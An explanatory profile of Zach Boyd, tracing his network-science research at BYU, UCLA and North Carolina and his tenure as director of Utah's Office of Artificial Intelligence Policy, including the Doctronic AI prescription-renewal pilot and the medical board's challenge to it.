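# Zach Boyd: from applied mathematics at Brigham Young University to director of Utah's AI policy office

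## Who is Zach Boyd, and how did he get from mathematics to state government?

Zachary M. (Zach) Boyd is an American applied mathematician and the first director of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a small agency within the state's Department of Commerce. He took the post in April 2024, on leave from the mathematics department of Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah. The Department of Commerce's *Meet the Staff* page still listed him as director in late November 2026.

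The office studies how people and companies in Utah use artificial intelligence (AI) and recommends changes in the law to the state Legislature. It also runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under supervision while the state temporarily relaxes some rules. The Legislature gave the office this power, Boyd said in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* (2025). The office neither regulates AI nor enforces rules about it, according to StateScoop's *How Utah's AI policy office is laying the foundation for governance* (2026). Boyd described its role there as developing legal frameworks and managing pilot projects. The Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL called the head of the office an "AI czar" in the headline of *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* (2026), but the job carries less power than that title might suggest.

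Most of Boyd's work before 2024 concerned networks, which in mathematics are sets of things (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as companies and their supply contracts. His curriculum vitae (CV), which runs to early 2023, lists no jobs in policy or public administration, so moving to state government was a change of profession.

### Degrees and research posts, 2008–2021

Boyd studied at BYU from 2008 to 2014, earning bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics with Michael Dorff as his adviser. He held a presidential scholarship from the university. In *Numbers and Networks*, a 2022 Futurum profile for school pupils, he recalled that teachers had encouraged him in mathematics from a young age but that he "had the hardest time picking a college major" because everything interested him. He also said that many of the classes he took never contributed directly to his career.

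Boyd's first research was in pure mathematics. His 2014 master's thesis dealt with harmonic mappings of the disk, a topic in complex analysis, and he published a research chapter, a journal article and a survey on related questions with Dorff and others in 2013 and 2014. He also taught a course in quantitative reasoning in spring 2013 and assisted in others, including linear algebra, group theory and a class on careers in mathematics. In the summer of 2014 he contributed to *Foundations of Applied Mathematics*, a textbook by Jeffrey Humpherys, Tyler Jarvis and Emily Evans whose first volume came out in 2017. This seems to be the earliest sign of his turn towards applied work. He later rejoined Jarvis and Evans as a colleague, and all three now appear in BYU ACME's *Faculty & Staff*, the faculty list of the university's programme in applied and computational mathematics.

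From 2014 to 2018 Boyd was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), under the applied mathematician Andrea L. Bertozzi. He held an NDSEG fellowship, which the US Department of Defense funds for doctoral study in science and engineering. His dissertation was on community detection, or splitting a network into groups whose members are more closely linked to each other than to the rest. He also organised a seminar on differential equations and machine learning in autumn 2015 and mentored undergraduates in UCLA's research programme in applied mathematics.

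In the summers of 2015, 2016 and 2017, Boyd worked as a graduate research assistant at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal weapons and science laboratory in New Mexico, where he mainly studied the mathematics of shock waves. In the summer of 2017 he also lectured at the Open Source Macroeconomics Laboratory at the University of Chicago. By the time he finished his doctorate, he had worked on pure mathematics, fluid physics and networks. His list of talks from those years includes some to audiences outside mathematics departments, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2017 and an AI seminar at the University of Southern California in 2018.

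Boyd was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill from 2018 to 2021, with the network scientist Peter J. Mucha as his adviser. He taught a course there on mathematical modelling in the life sciences and began working with people in more distant fields, including psychologists and a supply chain specialist. On *Zachary Boyd*, his academic home page at North Carolina, he later described his interests as "all kinds of applied math, modeling, and data science", usually involving networks.

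Some published accounts of Boyd's career get dates wrong or overstate his role. *Zachary Boyd*, his entry on the staff-profile website The Org, lists him at both North Carolina and Los Alamos until April 2022, ten months after the date it gives for his arrival at BYU. The Los Alamos date can hardly be right, because the entry describes him as a graduate student researcher there and he finished his doctorate in 2018. In a smaller discrepancy, the state's biography calls him a "research associate" at Los Alamos, while his CV lists him as a graduate assistant there for three summers. The CV is more reliable on both points because it is more detailed and internally consistent.

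### Teaching and mentoring at BYU

Boyd returned to BYU in 2021 as an assistant professor. He taught algorithm design and optimisation in his first autumn, then linear algebra, then a two-part course called Modeling with Uncertainty and Data from autumn 2022 into the winter term of 2023. He also sat on committees for graduate study, applied mathematics and undergraduate advising.

Boyd's mentoring stands out more than his courses. His CV lists 32 undergraduates, 11 graduate students and 9 students from REU programmes (research experiences for undergraduates, usually held over a summer) as mentees. The mathematics department gave him its distinguished mentor award in 2022. The CV doesn't give dates or places for these students, so he may have mentored some of them at UCLA and North Carolina. Even so, 32 undergraduates is a large number for someone who had been on a faculty for less than two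 years when he wrote the list.

His research group consisted mostly of undergraduates, which is unusual because doctoral students and their advisers tend to do the mathematics research at universities. He told Futurum that he wanted people who were just starting out to "experience the joy of diving deep into problems" and to learn how to teach themselves. His role was to point them in good directions and help them through the frustration. When they made progress, he said, they knew they had done something beyond almost anything they would do in a class. One student, Jason Vasquez, was then writing his own paper on how failures spread through supply chains and was due to co-author another. Vasquez said that he had known "next to nothing about research" when he joined and that Boyd had guided him at every step. Futurum exists to draw pupils into science and was unlikely to print a complaint,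 but the department's award of the same year is independent evidence that Boyd guided students well.

### The appointment of April 2024

The Legislature created the office in its 2024 session through S.B. 149. Representative Jefferson Moss and Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored the bill, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it in March. On April 30 the Utah Department of Commerce announced that it had appointed Boyd director.

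In its announcement, carried by TechBuzz News (2024), the department gave essentially one reason for choosing Boyd: his "extensive background in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning", which it expected to help the state explore the technology and develop policy. It also mentioned his teaching at BYU, his earlier posts, and a research lab that it described as working on AI, machine learning and mathematical modelling in psychology, economics and social networks. Margaret Busse, the department's executive director, spoke more about Utah than about Boyd. She said that the state was "pioneering the way for the responsible development and integration of AI technologies" and that she looked forward to the work the office would do under him. The department did not say in the release how it had searched for a director or whom else it had considered.

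The department's description, with its stress on AI, was a fair summary of what Boyd could understand and teach, but it somewhat overstated what he had published. No publication on his CV has "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in its title, and his entry in Brigham Young University's mathematics directory, *Zachary Boyd*, lists his interests as applied mathematics, network science and data science. Those fields overlap a good deal with AI, though, and his dissertation was about a version of a standard machine learning task, sorting data into groups. He had also told Futurum in 2022 that he was working with AI researchers on better algorithms for advertising. He had a working knowledge of machine learning, but none of the publications on his CV involved building or studying large language models.

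The office began work in May 2024, two months before its public opening. (Government Technology wrongly gives May as the month the Legislature created it.) Between those dates, FOX 13 interviewed Boyd for *New Utah office tasked with setting guardrails for AI*. He was then recruiting what the station called a "think tank". He said AI systems seem mysterious because billions of numbers, or even a trillion, determine how such a system behaves, and nobody can hold in mind what each of them does. He described the sandbox as a place to try things out "where we keep it small", so that not too much could go wrong.

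The office officially launched on July 8, 2024, at an event in Salt Lake City where Cox, Busse, Moss and Cullimore were among the speakers. Cox's remarks help explain why the state wanted a scientist in the post. In TownLift's *Utah launches 'first-in-the-nation' Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), he recalled technology companies running into rules that were 40 or 50 years old, in a state whose Legislature meets only 45 days a year. In Stefanich's *'Trust in technology'* (2024), he described the answer as a new model of government in which "we hired experts to be in this space" and had them work out the rules with the companies. Boyd told the same gathering that Utah had been able to "punch above our weight" in filling the office because people believed that it would get things done and move fast.

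According to TownLift, Alice Schwarze joined Boyd at the start as a research fellow, Brady Young as lead legal analyst and Greg Whisenant as a policy adviser. Schwarze's background is close to Boyd's. She is an expert in the mathematical modelling of social systems and had worked or studied at Dartmouth, the University of Washington, UCLA and Oxford, among other places. Half of the original team of four therefore came from academic modelling, and only one member had a legal title. By November 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce listed nine people on the team, including a consultant and a legal intern. Schwarze was by then co-head of research, Young and Whisenant were no longer listed, and Cam Bronson, a law graduate, headed policy and regulation.

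Boyd was frank about his inexperience as a regulator. In a Pluribus News *Q&A* in late 2024, he gave several reasons for choosing mental health as the office's first subject, including that it was narrow enough to finish before the next legislative session. He added that "we're also learning to be regulators" and that he did not want to start by governing hundreds of industries the office did not understand.

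The written record does not explain why Boyd took the job. The release gives only the department's reasons, and in his early interviews he talked about the work and hardly about himself. He came closest to giving a motive in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* (2024), where he said his main concern was practical. Congress would be "incredibly slow moving" on AI if it did anything at all, and the states were where people could try things out quickly. That is a reason for a state to have such an office, and presumably he found it persuasive, but it does not explain why a mathematician two or three years into a faculty post would leave his classes to run one. He also told FOX 13 that he hoped the office would be a huge benefit to the next generation in particular. Speaking of supply chains in 2022, he had said that governments and companies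 wanted to act but did not know which actions would help, and that he was trying to build tools to "produce good advice that we can have confidence in". This shows that he already saw advising decision-makers as one use of his mathematics, though it is weak evidence that he wanted to enter government.

### His standing at BYU

Boyd has kept his university post. KUER's *Utah's new Office of Artificial Intelligence will first focus on mental health* (2024) and Fierce Healthcare both described him at the office's launch as a BYU professor on leave. TownLift's report on the launch called him a "former" professor, but that was a mistake, or at best loose wording, because the state's staff page still listed him as on "long-term leave" from BYU more than two years later. No public source gives a date for his return.

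His exact rank is less certain. BYU's directory and the ACME faculty list both have him as an assistant professor, the usual entry rank for permanent faculty in the United States. *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*, an article from the University of Utah's SCI Institute about a paper he wrote with the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy, lists him as an associate professor, one rank higher. The state's page lists him as a professor, which is compatible with either, since Americans commonly use "professor" for all three ranks. There is little evidence to decide between assistant and associate. BYU is his employer and should have the more reliable record, but its directory entry still shows a class schedule for the spring and summer of 2023, so it could easily be missing a later promotion. The timing would also fit a promotion, since American universities tend to promote people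 to associate professor about five years after a first appointment.

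## What did he study as a mathematician?

Boyd's earliest papers, at BYU, were about harmonic mappings, which stretch a disk into another flat shape so that each coordinate varies across the disk like a steady temperature. At Los Alamos he studied shock waves that converge on a point and which gases and solids allow them. In *Publications*, Boyd lists four journal articles on shocks, including an editors' choice in *Physics of Fluids*. But from his doctorate onwards, his main subject was networks.

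### Scoring a split

Boyd's dissertation was on community detection, the task of finding groups in a network when nobody has labelled them. This requires a score for how good a proposed division is. The best-studied score is modularity, which compares the number of links inside the proposed groups with the number expected by chance.

Suppose a network has *m* links and node *i* has *kᵢ* of them. Every link has two ends, so there are 2*m* ends in all. If the ends joined up at random, nodes *i* and *j* would share about *kᵢkⱼ*/2*m* links. Modularity subtracts this expected number from the actual number *wᵢⱼ* and adds up the differences within groups:

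Q = (1/2m) Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of nodes in the same group, including each node paired with itself.

For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total, so 2*m* is 14, and the nodes of each triangle have seven link-ends. If each triangle is a group, the six links inside the groups count as 12, once in each direction. The count expected by chance is 7 × 7/14 = 3.5 for each triangle, or 7 in total. The score is therefore (12 − 7)/14 = 5/14, or about 0.36. With all the nodes in one group, the score is (14 − 14)/14 = 0. Putting one outer corner of a triangle in its own group and the other five nodes in another lowers the score to about −0.04.

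A network of six nodes is small enough to try every split. Large networks have too many splits to try, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one. Modularity also has known faults. Maximizing it produces groups even in random networks, and very different splits can have nearly the same score.

### Modularity as a boundary problem

In 2013 Hu, Laurent, Porter and Bertozzi connected modularity with total variation, a quantity from image processing. The total variation of a curve is the sum of its rises and falls. For a black shape on a white page, it is the length of the shape's outline. Software that cleans up noisy pictures reduces total variation because this removes speckle without blurring the edges. On a network, if each node inside a group is given the value 1 and every other node 0, the total variation is the number of links that cross the group's boundary.

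Boyd, Bae and colleagues (2017), in *Simplified energy landscape for modularity using total variation*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, found a simpler form of this connection. They proved that the split with the highest modularity is also the one with the lowest cost, where the cost is

Σ [ Cut(A) + (γ/2m) · vol(A)² ]

and the sum runs over the groups *A*. Cut(*A*) is the number of links leaving the group and vol(*A*) is the number of link-ends its nodes have. The first term charges for every cut link. The second penalises unequal groups, because for a given number of groups the squares add up to least when all are the same size. The user sets γ, which is 1 for ordinary modularity and higher for smaller groups. Splitting the two triangles costs 2 × (1 + 49/14) = 9, against 14 for leaving them whole. Modularity is 1 minus the cost divided by 2*m*, and 1 − 9/14 gives 5/14 again.

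The new formula is convex, or shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the bottom. The only obstacle left is the requirement that each node belong wholly to one group. Boyd and colleagues proved that dropping this requirement and letting nodes belong partly to several groups fails. The names of the groups are arbitrary, so swapping them leaves the formula's value unchanged. Averaging over all possible swaps puts every node equally in every group, and because the formula is convex, this average is never worse than the groupings that went into it. The bottom of the bowl is therefore a useless answer, in which every node of the two triangles is half in one group and half in the other.

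Their algorithm, Balanced TV, gets around this by alternating between partial and whole membership. It starts from a random split and lets membership spread along the links for a short time, as heat would, while a second force counteracts oversized groups. It then puts each node wholly in the group where its share is largest, and repeats until nothing changes. If the spreading time is too short, no node changes groups, and if it is too long, the original split is lost. They derived a bound for each case and set the time between the two, so users did not have to tune it by hand.

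They tested the method mostly on images. One data set had 70,000 handwritten digits, which they made into a network by linking each digit to the ten most similar ones. Another was a video of a gas plume, which became a network of 1.6 million nodes and 29 million links. The table compares Balanced TV with the 2013 method and with Louvain, a popular fast algorithm.

| Method | Digits: modularity | Digits: match with true labels | Digits: seconds | Plume: modularity | Plume: seconds |
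|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced TV | 0.92 | 90% | 59 | 0.64 | 1,284 |
| 2013 method | 0.91 | 80% | 167 | 0.64 | 39,196 |
| Louvain | 0.83 | 96% | 9 | 0.97 | 520 |

Balanced TV clearly improved on the 2013 method, especially in speed, but its results against Louvain were mixed. On the digits, Louvain had lower modularity but matched the true labels better. On the plume, Louvain had higher modularity, but only Balanced TV put the whole plume in one group (in pictures that the authors chose as the best-looking of thirty). High modularity did not guarantee an accurate grouping. About a quarter of the digit splits that Balanced TV found had higher modularity than the true one, but only about 4% of them were more than 95% accurate. Supplying the true labels for a tenth of the digits raised the best accuracy from 90% to 97%.

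According to a footnote in the paper, brief tests on social and biological networks were less encouraging. That is a limitation for a community detection method, since those are two of the field's main applications.

### Communities as crystals

Modularity is used to find groups of nodes with many links inside each group and few between groups. Some networks have a different pattern, such as a core that links to everything and a fringe that links only to the core. A stochastic block model can describe both patterns. It generates random networks by sorting the nodes into groups and linking each pair with a probability that depends on the groups they belong to. To analyse a real network, researchers find the groups and probabilities that would have made that network most likely.

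Boyd, Porter and Bertozzi proved in *Stochastic Block Models are a Discrete Surface Tension* (2018) that this search is equivalent to a network version of a problem in metallurgy. Metal consists of many small crystals. Each boundary between two crystals holds energy equal to its area times a surface tension that depends on how the crystals line up. When the metal is heated in the right way, some crystals grow while their neighbours shrink, and the total energy falls. In the network version, communities correspond to crystals, and the links between two communities are the boundary. Communities that seldom link to each other have a high surface tension, so each link between them adds more energy. A further term constrains the sizes of the communities.

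The analogy has limits. The material fixes the surface tensions in a metal, but in a network they have to be estimated along with the groups. And if nodes link mostly to nodes in other groups, as buyers do to sellers, a larger boundary lowers the energy instead of raising it.

Methods for simulating crystals could now be used to find communities in networks. Boyd and his colleagues adapted three of them, and all three recovered the groups planted in artificial networks. On Facebook friendship networks from three American universities, only mean-curvature flow did consistently well. It took 39 seconds on the Penn State network, which had 41,536 people and about 1.4 million friendships, while an older method that swaps nodes between groups took more than 26 hours to reach almost the same score. These were the best of three runs, and the user had to supply a rough number of groups in advance.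 The splits also fitted the model better than sorting students by graduation year or house did. Boyd and his colleagues did not conclude that they had found the true groups, because a real network can have several sensible divisions.

### Distance on a one-way network

Payments, web links and shipments run in one direction, unlike Facebook friendships. This makes it hard to define how far apart two nodes in such a network are, since a distance should be the same both ways. As a postdoctoral researcher in North Carolina, Boyd worked on a solution that uses random walks. Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues described it in *A metric on directed graphs and Markov chains based on hitting probabilities* (2020). In their model, a walker follows a randomly chosen outgoing link at every step, and *Qᵢⱼ* is the probability that the walker, after leaving *i*, reaches *j* before returning to *i*.

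This probability usually differs from *Qⱼᵢ*, the one for the opposite direction. The simplest version of the distance combines the two:

d(i, j) = −log √(Qᵢⱼ Qⱼᵢ)

Two nodes are close if a walker starting from either one will probably visit the other before returning to its starting node. The distances also obey the usual rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This follows from a second result in the paper, that *Qᵢⱼ* is at least *Qᵢₖ* times *Qₖⱼ* for any third node *k*, because the logarithm in the formula turns that product into a sum of distances.

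One example is a one-way road that forks into two branches, both of which lead back to its start. A walker on one branch must pass every other point on it before returning to the same point, so all points on a branch are at distance 0 from each other. To reach a given point on the other branch first, the walker must take the other turning at the fork, which happens half the time. The distance between the branches is therefore log 2, or about 0.69, however long they are. A measure based on travel time would give quite different results for long and short branches. Separate points at distance 0 are awkward, so the authors either merged such points or changed a parameter in the formula.

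Computing the distances and splitting the network based on them took 31 seconds on a desktop computer for a network of 10,000 nodes and about 38.7 million links. Much larger networks would be a problem, since doubling the number of nodes means roughly eight times the work. In tests on artificial networks with many links and faint groups, Boyd and colleagues found the groups more accurately with the new distance than without it. Two existing distances gave similar improvements, and one of them worked better than the new one. The stronger argument for the new distance is that it captures where walkers tend to go regardless of how long they take, which the other two do not. *Optimal transport distances for directed, weighted graphs* (2023), by other researchers, applies it to networks of communication between cells.

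### Supply chains

Boyd's supply-chain research began during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a study of medical equipment. *Ten-tier and Multi-scale Supply Chain Network Analysis of Medical Equipment* (2021), by Lavassani, Boyd and Bahar Movahedi, traced suppliers, their suppliers and so on through ten tiers. The network had about 45,000 firms and 115,000 relationships. The team then removed firms from the network, either at random or by deliberate attack, to see when it would break into pieces.

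The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, then gave Boyd $249,999 to extend this work. According to COVID Information Commons' *LEAPS-MPS*, a record of the grant (award 2137511), he had data on the significant supply links of every publicly traded firm in the world. He planned to make models of disruption more realistic and to study how failures spread, including through ties such as financing and shared patents. He also wanted to estimate how much the missing firms matter.

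Some firms are missing because most of the data, Futurum explained, come from reports that companies must file to be listed on a stock market, in which they name their major suppliers and customers. Small firms seldom file such reports, although some may be essential. Boyd gave the example of an imaginary pencil maker that buys wood, graphite and metal. Its metal supplier needs chemicals, and the chemical company needs pencils for its offices, so the chain forms a loop. If the chemical company were small and private, the filings might not show the loop. Boyd's team used statistical methods to work out where such firms might fit in.

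He was looking for a middle way between two kinds of model. Mathematicians had tended to ask only how well connected a network is, which he called "far too simplistic". Supply-chain specialists try to track the actual flow of goods, which is hard to do for thousands or millions of companies.

In a 2023 simulation, managers who were free to change suppliers made swings in demand worse in calm times but recovered about three times faster after a shock. Boyd cautioned against drawing conclusions about real life from one model. His part in the work is unclear, because the conference paper that probably reports it, *Who Gets the Whip?* by Burrows, Hamilton and Grimsman (2023), does not list him as an author.

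### Families, drinking and opinions

Boyd also took part in several smaller projects. *The persistent homology of genealogical networks* (Boyd, Callor and colleagues, 2023) compares 101 family networks with 31 other social networks and finds that families have a distinct pattern of large loops, probably because people usually marry outside their close kin. Boyd wrote *Psychological distance intervention reminders reduce alcohol consumption frequency in daily life* (Jovanova, Cosme and colleagues, 2023), whose title gives the result, with 14 others, and his CV lists a related paper on exercise, sleep and wellbeing in students. *Targeting influence in a harmonic opinion model* (Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues, 2024) studies which members of a network a company or party should win over when rivals are doing the same, and proves that picking the best person at each step achieves at least 63% of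 the greatest possible influence.

### How much of this was machine learning?

Part of this research was in machine learning, the background Utah stressed when it appointed Boyd. Community detection is a form of unsupervised learning, in which a program sorts data without labelled examples. Boyd tested Balanced TV on handwritten digits, a standard test in machine learning. The version that used labels for a tenth of the digits was semi-supervised learning. The work on harmonic mappings and shock waves was not machine learning, and the supply-chain research was mainly network modelling.

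None of this work closely resembles a modern language model, which learns from a vast amount of text and applies what it has learned to new questions. Balanced TV doesn't carry anything it learns from one network to the next. Its user chooses a few settings, and Boyd and his co-authors could prove some facts about its behaviour, such as when it will get stuck. In the paper on one-way networks, he and his colleagues also discussed techniques that learn to represent each node as a list of numbers. They said the main drawbacks of these techniques were that they are complex and hard to interpret or analyse.

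Like Boyd's research, language models rely on linear algebra and on minimising functions with many local minima. Their developers also have to optimise a score that only approximates what they want. Boyd had met that problem in his work with handwritten digits, where many wrong answers scored higher than the right one.

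## What has he done as director of the AI office?

Boyd's powers come from S.B. 149, the 2024 act that created the office. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the director oversees the office's management and operations, and nearly every other duty belongs to the office itself. The office's main duty is to run the learning laboratory, a programme for studying chosen uses of AI. Before November 30 each year, the office must report to a legislative committee on the laboratory's findings, the agreements the office has signed and the legislation it recommends.

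The office's strongest tool is its sandbox, which uses contracts called regulatory mitigation agreements to give individual companies conditional relief from named rules. The company has to show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it has a plan for limiting the risks. Boyd can't grant relief alone, because the head of the agency responsible for the rules must also join the agreement. All other laws still apply to the company. The office must audit it regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

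The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (H.B. 320) widened these powers when it took effect on May 6, 2026. The office can now also sign joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how an existing rule applies to an AI product instead of waiving it. Courts, public schools, universities and local governments can enter either kind of agreement. A test can last three years, up from two. But the bill removed the office's duty to set benchmarks with participating companies.

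These powers are temporary. The Utah Legislature (2025) extended the act in a bill sponsored by Cullimore and Moss, and the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025), in the version that took effect that May, repeals the whole chapter on July 1, 2027. The office would lose its legal basis that day unless lawmakers moved the date again.

### Mental health chatbots

The office began with mental health. Utah licenses its therapists, so a company whose chatbot comes close to giving therapy could be accused of practising without a licence. The office recommended informed consent, limits on advertising and the sale of users' data, and a safe harbor, which would legally protect companies that can show they followed listed good practices. Legislators were considering its recommendations by November 2024, according to a report listed on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *News and Media*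 page.

In December 2024 the state announced its first mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office was therefore testing such a chatbot while the Legislature was still deciding the rules.

In its 2025 session, the Legislature passed H.B. 452, a law on mental health chatbots that followed the recommendations fairly closely. With a few exceptions, companies may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what users type. A chatbot may still promote a product if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsor, but the company may not use the conversation to target advertisements. The safe harbor protects a company against an accusation of unlicensed practice if it files a written safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover matters such as the role of licensed therapists, testing, and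 what happens when a user is at risk of harm.

The closest the law comes to informed consent is a disclosure rule. The chatbot must tell people that it is AI, not a human, before they first use it, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. This is less than medical consent, which requires a patient to learn the risks of a treatment and agree to it.

The office also issued a 54-page guidance letter with best practices for using AI in therapy. The office's news page dates the announcement April 30, 2024, but the office had not yet opened then, and the order of items on the page suggests 2025. The letter is advisory, unlike the law the Legislature passed, which is binding.

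### The Doctronic agreement

The main dispute of Boyd's tenure is about AI prescription renewals. Doctronic, which runs a free online health chatbot and offers $39 video visits with doctors, proposed that its AI renew routine prescriptions, which in Utah normally requires a licensed professional. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 6, 2026) calls the partnership the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

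The parties had signed the contract more than two months earlier. Boyd and Doctronic's Matt Pavelle signed on October 23, 2025, and the last signature is dated October 24. The third party was the state's Division of Professional Licensing, directed by Mark Steinagel. The division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients kept their right to sue. These terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title.

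A patient who wants a renewal creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal.

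What happens next depends on the phase of the pilot:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The AI may only renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, and each renewal is for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It is limited to an agreed list of about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The system must pass a case to a doctor if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

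The contract lets Boyd, as director, approve changes to the company's plan in writing after consulting the division. This may explain why Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from about August 2026, describes a looser phase two, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. The article's description could also be a mistake.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

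The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the division, learned of the pilot only after it had started. When Boyd attended the board's meeting in March 2026, the audience was frustrated. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, several members said the company was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the service was a "direct-to-consumer offering" and the choice was the patient's. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

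On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the office a letter from 11 of its 14 members. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without these checks, they said, patients who keep refilling may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

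Boyd and Steinagel refused the next day. In their letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they argued mainly that the programme was already operating safely because it was still in phase one, with a doctor reviewing every refill decision. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also pointed out that the board's role was advisory, and suggested in a footnote that its members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

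Their answer was reasonable for phase one, but it did much less to address the board's concern about the later phases. In phase two, a patient could take the medicine before a doctor reviewed the case, and in phase three, doctors would never review most cases. Boyd and Steinagel replied that the pilot would advance only if the system proved safe. The department told KUER that state law didn't require it to consult the board. That appears to be right, since the office has to consult the relevant agencies and the division signed the contract. Still, not consulting the board was a poor way to win over the doctors whose judgment the pilot was supposed to match.

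### The outside critics

Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the board had "a lot of valid concerns". He objected that neither of the usual checks was operating. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which he thinks include this system, but it had signalled a hands-off approach to AI. States regulate the practice of medicine, but Utah had waived its rules. He also saw flaws in how Doctronic collected data, so patients might be harmed without anyone learning much. He wanted the state to suspend the programme and redesign it.

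Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, was open to AI prescribing but said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch, according to an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The story dates the board's letter to March, perhaps confusing it with the meeting.) Doctronic's proposal supports his criticism, because the evidence in it was a study by the company's own scientists of 500 online urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

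Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two other problems, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The contract did not make clear how far Doctronic would be responsible for errors that injured patients. She also saw a risk of "scope creep", in which a company changes its system after approval without the same scrutiny as before.

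Mello is now on the office's panel of outside advisers, along with Boyd's co-author Nina de Lacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* page. The panel reviews proposals and suggests safeguards, but the office makes every decision. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the office had also set up a joint working group with the medical board. "We don't want a sense that there's any kind of infighting," he said.

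### Health records and riskier drugs

One criticism was that Doctronic did not have patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not, for example, whether their kidney function has since declined. In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make access to records a condition of the pilot.

The office decided not to require full records. Under its recommended option, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record why any declined. The office argued that much ordinary prescribing also happens without full records. For example, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on what the pharmacy has on file. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people the pilot was meant to help, since by one estimate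 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

The office acknowledged in the memorandum that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist or an emergency doctor meets the patient, which makes up for some of the missing information, and a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. The office was less candid about the list of drugs. It argued that records would add little because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet later in the memorandum it asked for laboratory results on file for patients taking any of three blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone. If those drugs need laboratory results, the list had not left out every drug that needs monitoring.

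The office also proposed tighter rules. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to have the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before every refill of a blood thinner. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a cap on damages that could be as low as $200.

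Some of these changes followed. Boyd's slides for a later discussion with the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list updated liability terms, improved requirements on records and the removal of one drug. The Associated Press reported that "several" drugs had come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Both counts could be right, because the office had removed several others before the launch on the advice of clinical experts, according to the memorandum. Liability remains an open question. Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that the courts had not settled whether a company in this position bears the responsibility a doctor normally would.

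### The first results

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said it did not yet have strong evidence of any benefit.

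In May the state published figures for the first five months. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information on the other six. Doctors thought the AI had not needed to pass on about nine of the 28 cases.

The headline rate of agreement on renewals was therefore 91%. The state also reported a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. This method can only raise the score, because the second doctor reviewed only the first doctor's refusals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. The office has since started an independent evaluation. Boyd's slides include a fairer comparison, in which doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they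 agreed with each other.

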